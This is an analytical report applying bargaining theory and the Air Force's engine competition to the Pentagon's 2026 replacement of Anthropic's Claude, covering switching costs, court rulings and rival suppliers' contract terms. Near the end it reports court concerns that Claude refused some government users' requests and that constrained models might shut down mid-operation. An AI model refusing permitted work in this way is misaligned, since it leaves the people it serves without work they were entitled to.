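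Nash assumed that both parties were rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences, and he did not model the haggling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) does so with two models in which the parties take turns making offers. They settle in one model because they prefer to agree sooner, and in the other because the talks might break down. As those pressures become very small, the outcome in both models approaches Nash's.

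The less patient side gets a smaller share. If the department loses 2% of the deal's value with each month of delay and A loses only 1%, the department gets a third of the gain instead of half, according to a formula in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). The department can wait longer if it keeps using the model during a dispute than if A has already cut it off.

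### When a second supplier changes the deal

A party's *outside option* is the best result it can get if the negotiation fails. Economists often assumed that each party would get the value of its outside option plus an equal share of the rest. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that this is naive, because an outside option should not affect the deal unless the party would actually take it.

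Suppose the department could gain $88 million by going to Company B. The older method gives it that amount plus half of the remaining $112 million, or $144 million. On the strategic view it still gets $100 million, because A has no reason to believe that the department would leave a deal worth $100 million for one worth $88 million. If B's offer is instead worth $142 million, A has to match it, so the department gets $142 million and A keeps $58 million.

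The experimental evidence is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that the strategic prediction did well against the older one. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied more of the conditions, and its results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Behaviour still tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted a larger difference. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which way a new rival will move the terms than for predicting the exact price.

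A poor outside option can also matter if something beyond either party's control, such as a change of minister, might end negotiations. Each side then has to consider what it would be left with if the talks broke down. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein measure the gains from a deal against that outcome, so even an $88 million alternative would improve the department's terms.

The department's bargaining power also depends on how B sells. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe one seller facing two buyers who value the goods differently, and the same reasoning applies to one buyer and two suppliers. Suppose a deal with B would create a gain of $178 million after switching costs. If A and B bid openly against each other, the department gets about $178 million from A. If it has to negotiate with one supplier at a time, and B would also insist on half the gain, leaving A would bring the department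 only $89 million. A can then ignore B and keep its $100 million. A near-equal rival helps the buyer most when it publishes its prices or badly wants the contract.

### The most a buyer would give up

A supplier's *leverage* over a buyer is the most that the buyer would give up to keep it:

leverage = *V*₁ − *V*₂ + *S*

Here *V*₁ is the value of the supplier's model to the buyer, *V*₂ is the value of the best alternative that permits everything the buyer wants to do, and *S* is the cost of switching. The formula assumes that the alternative's price equals the first supplier's cost. If the rival charges more, the difference adds to the first supplier's leverage.

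In the invented case, suppose each month of B's lag costs the department $6 million over the two years. Switching to B costs the department $40 million if its systems have only A's model installed, and $4 million if they have several suppliers' models. B also has costs of $40 million and will sell at that price to win the contract. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| B's lag | Models installed | Value of A's lead | Switching cost | A's leverage | Department's gain from leaving | A's profit if it stays |
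|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | A's only | 72 | 40 | 112 | 88 | 100 |
| 12 months | Several | 72 | 4 | 76 | 124 | 76 |
| 3 months | A's only | 18 | 40 | 58 | 142 | 58 |
| 3 months | Several | 18 | 4 | 22 | 178 | 22 |

A's profit equals its leverage except when B is a year behind and only A is installed. In that case, ordinary bargaining already gives the department half the gain, which is more than it could get by leaving.

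The two lags are close to those of the first rivals to match GPT-4 and GPT-5. When the lag is short, most of A's leverage comes from switching costs, which make up $40 million of the $58 million it has with a three-month lead and no other model installed. A buyer can therefore reduce its supplier's leverage considerably by installing a second model before any dispute begins.

Suppose A forbids a use worth $50 million to the department. The department will accept this in every case except the last, where A's leverage is only $22 million. But the restriction reduces the profit A can make even when the department stays. With a three-month lead and only its own model installed, A has $58 million of leverage. The restriction uses up $50 million of that, leaving A at most $8 million of profit.

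A department with several models installed may be able to keep A for most of its work and send B the work A forbids. If B's model is 7.5% less valuable for that work, as it is for the whole contract, the department loses less than $4 million by using B for it. A's refusal then has little effect on what the department does, unless the department insists that every supplier accept the same terms.

The least realistic assumption is that each month of lag reduces a model's value to the buyer by the same amount. A model three months behind may be useless for a job that only the leading model can do, while much of the work on OpenRouter goes to models that are many months behind. Two offices in the same department that do different work could therefore give the same supplier very different amounts of leverage.

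### Why a supplier may refuse a buyer who can replace it

Conceding can cost the supplier money too. Some staff may resign, some users may leave, and other customers may ask for the same exception. Suppose A expects to make $1 billion from other customers over the two years and thinks conceding would reduce that by 3%, or $30 million.

In the three cases where the department would stay, it values the forbidden use at $50 million and could compensate A for the loss, so both sides do better if A concedes. In the last case, A has at most $22 million to gain from the contract, so it would lose money by paying $30 million to keep it. A supplier may therefore be more willing to refuse a buyer who can easily replace it, because competition has already removed most of the profit it would lose. The refusal is also less effective, because the buyer can get what it wants from another supplier.

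Refusal could also drive away other customers who worry that A might one day forbid something they need. A very large buyer can be worth more than its own contract, because other buyers may follow its choice. A supplier that relies on one customer for most of its income will find it much harder to refuse.

A supplier could announce that it will never concede. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that such commitments are easy to make, since the other side can dismiss a "final" offer if keeping to it would hurt the party that made it. A published policy is more believable when staff and customers would punish the company for dropping it. Public commitments can also prevent agreement, as in a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which bargainers commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down. In that model, increasing the loss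 does not necessarily make failure to agree less likely.

*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* gives another reason why talks can fail. In its model, a worker with a better offer asks the current employer for a raise. If both are patient, many wages are possible, and the worker may leave even though earlier theories predicted the two would always settle. A broken contract is therefore weak evidence that no deal could have suited both sides.

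### How the US Air Force built itself an alternative

A buyer can also create an outside option by *second sourcing*, bringing in another supplier so that the first has to keep competing after it wins the contract. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models this for weapons purchases. The developer makes the first batch, then a second company bids against it for the rest. Practice has usually lowered the developer's costs, and it knows those costs better than the government does. Anton and Yao worked out which contracts would get the developer to reveal its costs at the lowest expense to the government. If the developer admits that its costs are high, the government must be able to stop buying the new weapon and fall back on its older, more expensive system.

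The best-known example is the US Air Force's 1980s purchase of fighter engines, nicknamed the Great Engine War. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm, 1993) describes how it began. Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine, in service from 1974, sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. It also wore out quickly, and the Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay to fix it. General Electric (GE), which had lost the contests for three fighters, developed a rival engine with its own money. The Air Force began to fund that engine in 1979, partly as a threat to get better performance from Pratt.

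In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt, and it divided its orders again each year after that. The shares for 1986 come from Drewes (1987), *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, and the later ones from the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* and *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

| Fiscal year | GE's share | Pratt's share |
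|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 75% | 25% |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1988 | 45% | 55% |
| 1990, existing engines | 36% | 64% |

Pratt made concessions before it had lost the business and made more afterwards. It offered improvements earlier than the Air Force had expected, charged less for each engine and later cut the price of its warranties. Drewes wrote that competition had achieved "what trust, personal cajoling, and public rebukes failed to accomplish". The Air Force could also move part of its order from one company to the other without dropping either, which made its threat more believable than a threat to abandon Pratt entirely.

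The engines improved too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* reports that the first competing models had 5 to 15% more thrust than the old engine and were twice as reliable and twice as easy to maintain. Some of that gain might have come without competition, since Pratt was already developing improvements.

Keeping two suppliers was expensive at first. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that splitting the order cost more than giving it all to either company. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), Pratt had set much higher prices for anything less than the whole order, and the Air Force gave it a share anyway to keep the competition going. GAO still judged the decision reasonable. The Air Force expected future savings, more responsive suppliers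 and protection if one factory stopped production.

The size of the savings is uncertain because nobody could observe what Pratt would have charged without a rival. The Air Force first expected to save $3 billion, but Drewes notes that this assumed it would buy 250 aircraft a year when the budget allowed fewer than 160. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*, the Air Force later raised its estimate to more than $4 billion over 20 years.

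A second supplier also needs enough work to justify its fixed costs. An Air Force official told Congress that two suppliers made sense for 3,000 fighter engines but probably not for 50 transport-aircraft engines. For the later F-35 fighter, Congress provided about $2.5 billion to develop a second engine, and the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* put the cost of finishing it at another $900 million. Congress stopped the funding in 2011, after the Defense Department argued that the savings from competition would not repay the development cost.

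A second supplier costs AI buyers much less, because other customers and investors have already paid for the rival models and a department pays mainly to test and install one. The Air Force waited seven years after first funding GE's engine to receive the finished product, while a near-equal AI model may already be on sale. The buyer also doesn't always need a formal contest. IDA, a research institute that advises the US Defense Department, notes that the armed services more often press a supplier by buying fewer of its weapons and more of a close substitute than by holding such a contest. A department with several AI models installed could do the same by moving work from one model to another.

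But Pratt and the Air Force were arguing about money and reliability, and Pratt did not object to how the Air Force used the engines. The case is good evidence that a rival can get a supplier to lower its price or improve its product, but much weaker evidence that a rival can get a supplier to drop a restriction on how its product is used.

### When every close rival has the same restriction

Splitting orders does not guarantee competition. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* describes a theoretical result in which two suppliers that share production have strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs. AI suppliers could also keep similar restrictions without an agreement, because their staff and customers want similar things.

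If B forbids the same use as A, B no longer sets *V*₂. Suppose the best supplier that allows the use is Company C, which is 12 months behind, and the department has all three models installed. The department will then leave A only if the forbidden use is worth more than $76 million, compared with $22 million if B allowed it. B still competes on price, so the department still pays a low price and A's profit stays at $22 million.

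The arrangement is fragile because a single close rival can end it by allowing the forbidden use. If that use is worth $50 million, B could win the contract by dropping its restriction and make up to $28 million. The restrictions therefore last only if each close rival expects that dropping its own would lose it more than it would earn. An agreement between the suppliers might be more stable but, unlike separate decisions, could break competition law.

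If two suppliers' contracts forbid the same use but only one supplier checks what the customer does, the other is still an outside option. A comparison of the contracts therefore has to cover exceptions, monitoring and the right to end the contract, as well as the forbidden uses.

### When the buyer can punish as well as leave

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other without its consent. Governments, unlike ordinary customers, can also exclude a company from other contracts or open investigations. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats. Each side commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and both measure their gains against the result of carrying out those threats.

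Suppose that, in the earlier invented contract with no rival supplier, the department can do $60 million of damage to A if talks fail, at a cost of $10 million to itself. A deal now leaves the two sides $270 million better off in total than a failure would, so each gains $135 million. The department ends up with $125 million and A with $75 million. The threat has moved $25 million from A to the department, even though the department hasn't carried it out.

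The effect on a restriction can be larger. With a three-month lag and several models installed, A would rather lose a contract worth $22 million than make a concession that costs it $30 million. If refusing also brings a $60 million penalty, A loses $82 million by refusing, so it does better to concede unless conceding costs more than that. A penalty can exceed the value of the buyer's contract because it can also reduce A's income from other customers.

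The threat works only if A believes it. Once the talks have failed, punishing A costs the department $10 million and gets it nothing from A. The department may still punish A to warn its other suppliers. But those suppliers may then charge more for the added risk or avoid government work, so even if the punishment wins this dispute, the government could have fewer alternatives in the next one.

### Predictions for the procurement record

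The Defense Department's replacement of Claude in 2026 makes it possible to check several of these predictions:

- **Switching costs.** Offices that had installed only Claude should have taken longer and spent more to replace it than offices with several models. If they all switched within days at little expense, Anthropic had little leverage beyond its lead in quality.
- **The value of the forbidden uses.** If a near-equal rival allowed them, the department should have left rather than accept Anthropic's restrictions. If it later returned on the old terms, the uses were worth less than it claimed or the rivals were worse at the work than their scores suggested.
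- **The replacements' terms.** If the other leading companies kept similar restrictions, the department should have ended up with terms close to those it had rejected. If one company dropped them, the others should have come under pressure to follow.
- **Income from other customers.** Anthropic should have been able to hold out if most of its income came from elsewhere and its other customers stayed. If many of them left too, the refusal cost it far more than the contract.
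- **Punishment.** A buyer that can leave cheaply has little need to punish the supplier. Penalties that went beyond cancelling the contract would suggest that leaving was expensive or that the department wanted to influence other companies.
- **Second sourcing.** After the dispute, the department should have kept several suppliers installed even where one would have been cheaper.

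## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

When the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Google had models about as capable as Claude on general tests, but Claude was the only one publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks. Anthropic therefore had hardly any lead in quality, and most of its bargaining power came from the difficulty of removing a model that people already used. OpenAI agreed within hours to take over, but moving the work took more than six months.

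### How Claude reached the classified networks

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Palantir, which builds data software for the military, hosted the model inside secure networks, where staff used it to turn raw information into readable intelligence. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent working alone. It was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

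According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

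Anthropic let the military use Claude for more purposes than ordinary customers could, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, and could not alter or shut down an installed model. In that respect, Claude Gov was more like a downloaded open-weight model than the Claude that businesses rent. Anthropic could still withhold the next version, which is a serious threat when a model falls behind the frontier within months.

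### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform for staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an *all-lawful-purposes term*, a clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

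Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations for the department. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. On weapons, he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

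The department objected in principle to a supplier having a veto, whether or not it planned either use. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a department statement that it would not let a vendor insert itself into the chain of command. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If he is right, the department also had a practical reason to object, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during a battle. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations.

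Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

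| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and similar users to phase it out |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic |
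| 27 February, within hours | OpenAI announces an agreement covering classified networks |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designation |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives his letter, and Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

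Trump posted his order more than an hour before the deadline. On 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security. But on 4 March he emailed Amodei to say that the department's lawyers had reviewed his latest draft and that he hoped the new wording would work. The judge thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public, but the talks collapsed that week.

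### Minutes to install, months to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another, and the magazine reported that the swap itself takes minutes. It takes far longer for a replacement to pass the security reviews required for classified systems and for engineers to disconnect Claude from each tool built around it. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

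Users also have to learn a new model's faults. After months with Claude, they know which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. The people with the most elaborate ways of working with Claude had the most to relearn. A department that counted only its installed models would overlook this extra work for its staff.

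The military therefore kept Claude on its networks as the war with Iran began. In the same post that called for the designation, Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying the department for up to six months. Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations.

The next table compares how quickly some federal users cut off or replaced Claude. The civilian dates come from the court order, and the Defense Department's figure comes from Michael.

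| User | What it did | Time from 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access | Same day |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 4 days |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | About a week |
| Defense Department, classified systems | Moved about 90% of the work | 195 days |

On 10 September, nine days after the 180 days ran out, Michael said he expected to finish the move by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

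In October the department said it had completed the move. But the BBC reported that Claude was still in Maven shortly before, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Engineers might have moved the daily work to other models and left Claude installed, or some Maven users might have switched much later than others. Either way, the full replacement took at least seven months. "Months ago" is too vague to show how quickly the military's most important AI system switched models.

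A California judge blocked the government's orders in March, though she left the department free to change suppliers. Some offices may therefore have felt less pressure to meet the deadline, so the slow move doesn't prove that officials worked slowly. The civilian agencies' speed doesn't prove that switching was easy either, because blocking a chatbot takes a day but the people who used it still have work to do. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was asking staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

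Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, told O'Brien and Toropin that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The contrast with the Pentagon fits the prediction about switching costs, but the comparison is imperfect because Lockheed was forecasting its own costs and the Pentagon had to get new models through classified security reviews. Trade associations told the California court that other contractors among their members had lost contracts, seen their work thrown into disarray and faced rebuilding products they sold to the government.

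None of these accounts gives the cost of the migration, but the time required alone suggests that Anthropic had considerable leverage in February, even though its models had no clear lead. The department was willing to migrate anyway, which means it valued an unrestricted contract, or the principle behind one, more than avoiding the months of disruption it expected.

### Why Michael thinks one supplier was a mistake

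In September Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if the military had relied on Google's Gemini, or some other model, and it had fallen behind the leading models. He said the department's main aim was to have several models, because the leader changes every month and perhaps every week.

Epoch AI's scores support him on the main point, though a leading model has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. The department needed 28 weeks, four times as long, to move 90% of its classified work, so it could not keep up with the frontier by replacing one supplier with another. To keep up, it would have to approve several models in advance and move work between them, as the Air Force moved orders between its two engine makers.

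Michael's argument is harder to reconcile with leaving out Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best models by Epoch's September scores, and a department that wants protection against a supplier falling behind would normally keep both. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, as the theory predicted, but if OpenAI falls behind, it cannot turn to the company most likely to be ahead.

He also said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was relaying other people's opinions, had led the break with Anthropic, and gave no survey or test results. The comparison may have been unfair to Claude. An installed copy doesn't change, so unless the department kept approving new versions of a model it was removing, users were comparing new releases of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. The remark about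 Grok's speed is easier to believe because users can notice speed without judging an answer's quality.

Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent were less enthusiastic about their tools. One used GenAI.mil wherever possible and made staff run their work through AI, but admitted it was not perfect. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

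That twelvefold difference is weak evidence about whether Claude is better than ChatGPT or Grok. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let staff connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI in their email. Claude would probably have lost much of its advantage under the same limits. For this official at least, those limits mattered far more than the small differences between leading models, which makes it hard to judge the switch by how users feel about the replacements.

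### Two designations and two courts

A *supply chain risk designation* bars a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds. Hegseth made two, under different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the California case concerned section 3252, while the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned section 4713. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

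The court in California suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

The government's reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

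Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could do neither. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so their only remaining argument was a loss of trust in Anthropic.

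The court concluded that Anthropic's public criticism had caused that loss of trust and that the government had punished the company for protected speech. It also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had broken the law on designations. But it rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier.

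Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the Washington case, objected that the judge had overlooked the department's position as a customer. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

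The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the main reasons: restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and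 the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation, and that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas was particularly worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This argument applies even if Anthropic has no remote control over Claude, since a model that nobody can alter may still refuse a request because of its training.

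But the refusals that the government stressed in California happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Any AI model might refuse a request or fail unexpectedly. Testing every supplier's models before deployment would address that risk more broadly than excluding Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

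On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, therefore expects it to rehear this one too. The case was still open in November.

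The Washington decision did not overturn the California one because the two courts ruled on different laws. The department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the California ruling still stands against Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government has also been inconsistent about the company. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and a day later Michael said the designation remained in force, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

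### Leaving a supplier and punishing it

Any customer can threaten to change suppliers, and the threat becomes stronger as rivals catch up. A designation, however, depends on the government's legal powers, so Hegseth could have designated Anthropic even if Claude had been a year ahead of every other model. His department would then have suffered more from losing it.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute. American courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract, but the California judge held that this did not cover a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies.

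Anthropic stood to lose much more from the department's punitive measures than from losing it as a customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was seeking a court order, and the estimate assumed that the measures would take full effect. But even a loss of $1 billion would have been five times the agreement's maximum value.

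Anthropic refused anyway. It told the court that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose. This suggests that conceding would also have badly harmed the company, perhaps because staff would have left. Anthropic may also have expected a court to intervene, as one did 27 days after Trump's order, so its refusal doesn't show that it would have accepted the full loss.

Other customers reacted in mixed ways. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one of its partners moved a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Yet O'Brien and Toropin reported that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in the first week of March, and that it had become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. The publicity probably helped the company keep the confidence of other customers,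 although free users are not a substitute for defence contracts.

The government argued that Anthropic's later growth showed it had not suffered much. The judge gave this argument little weight because the figures came from April and June, after she had suspended the measures. Those figures can't show how much the company would have lost without the injunction. The case fits the prediction that a supplier with plenty of other income can hold out, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic could have done so under the full penalties.

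Both of bargaining theory's explanations for penalties like these seem to apply. The department needed more than six months to replace Claude, so it had a reason to press for a concession before it had to switch. The judge also thought the public attacks were meant to make an example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors.

Such an example could also drive suppliers away. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about their position. The leading AI companies have not been deterred so far. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, and xAI's models are in use on Maven. Acting in a personal capacity, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief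 supporting Anthropic, but their objections did not keep OpenAI off the department's networks.

### If no rival had been close

Hegseth pointed to "many other vendors" three days before the deadline, and OpenAI was ready to take over on the evening of the deadline. Having other models that were nearly as good may have helped the department defy Anthropic, but these events don't prove that this was the only reason it could.

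On Epoch's scores, Claude had no clear lead at any time from autumn 2025, when the department first demanded the new clause, to the end of February. The case therefore can't show whether the department would have acted differently without a close alternative. It might have made the same demand of a supplier with no close competitor, since Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract and the department presented the issue as a matter of military authority.

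The effect of close rivals also can't be separated here from that of politics and personality. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. A supplier that had made the same two demands quietly, or one on better terms with the administration, might have reached a compromise. An ordinary company in the department's position could have cancelled its contract but could not have designated Anthropic a security risk, so the outcome is a poor guide to disputes between private businesses.

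There is some evidence that a larger lead would have helped Anthropic, because the government was more willing to overlook the dispute when the company had something its rivals lacked. After Anthropic announced its stronger Mythos model in April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model, even though the Defense Department kept its designation in place.

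A larger lead could also have made the department more forceful. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would have made the most sense if Claude had been irreplaceable, because the government has little reason to compel one company to supply a model when it can buy an equally good one elsewhere. Without a comparable model to buy, the department might have accepted Anthropic's two limits, or it might have tried to force the company to supply Claude without them.

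## What the replacement suppliers agreed to

Every company that agreed to take over Claude's work accepted wording Anthropic had refused, which lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose. OpenAI and Google say they still oppose the two uses Anthropic ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. Their contracts differ mainly in how much each company can check and what it can do if it objects.

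### The terms side by side

xAI signed first. On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified networks for "all lawful uses", according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. The department therefore had a willing supplier before its talks with Anthropic failed. But xAI was not one of the three companies that shared the top of Epoch's index that winter, so OpenAI's agreement four days later probably gave the department a stronger replacement.

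Google extended an existing contract to classified networks in late April. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection.

| Supplier | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Technical safeguards | If the company objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
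| Anthropic, until February | Many military uses, with two exceptions | Contract forbids both | Anthropic cannot see or block uses | It can withhold new versions |
| xAI, February | All lawful uses | None reported | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, February and March | All lawful purposes | Contract forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans and ties the weapons limit to law and policy | OpenAI runs its own filters | It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms |
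| Google, April | Any lawful government purpose | Contract language that critics call non-binding | Google adjusts its safety settings on request | It has no veto over lawful decisions |
| Other suppliers, May | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The evidence for this comparison is uneven. OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, and Google's terms come from press reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to Hegseth that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the eight agreements beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in September, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, that the records included only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's.

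### OpenAI's claim to stronger limits

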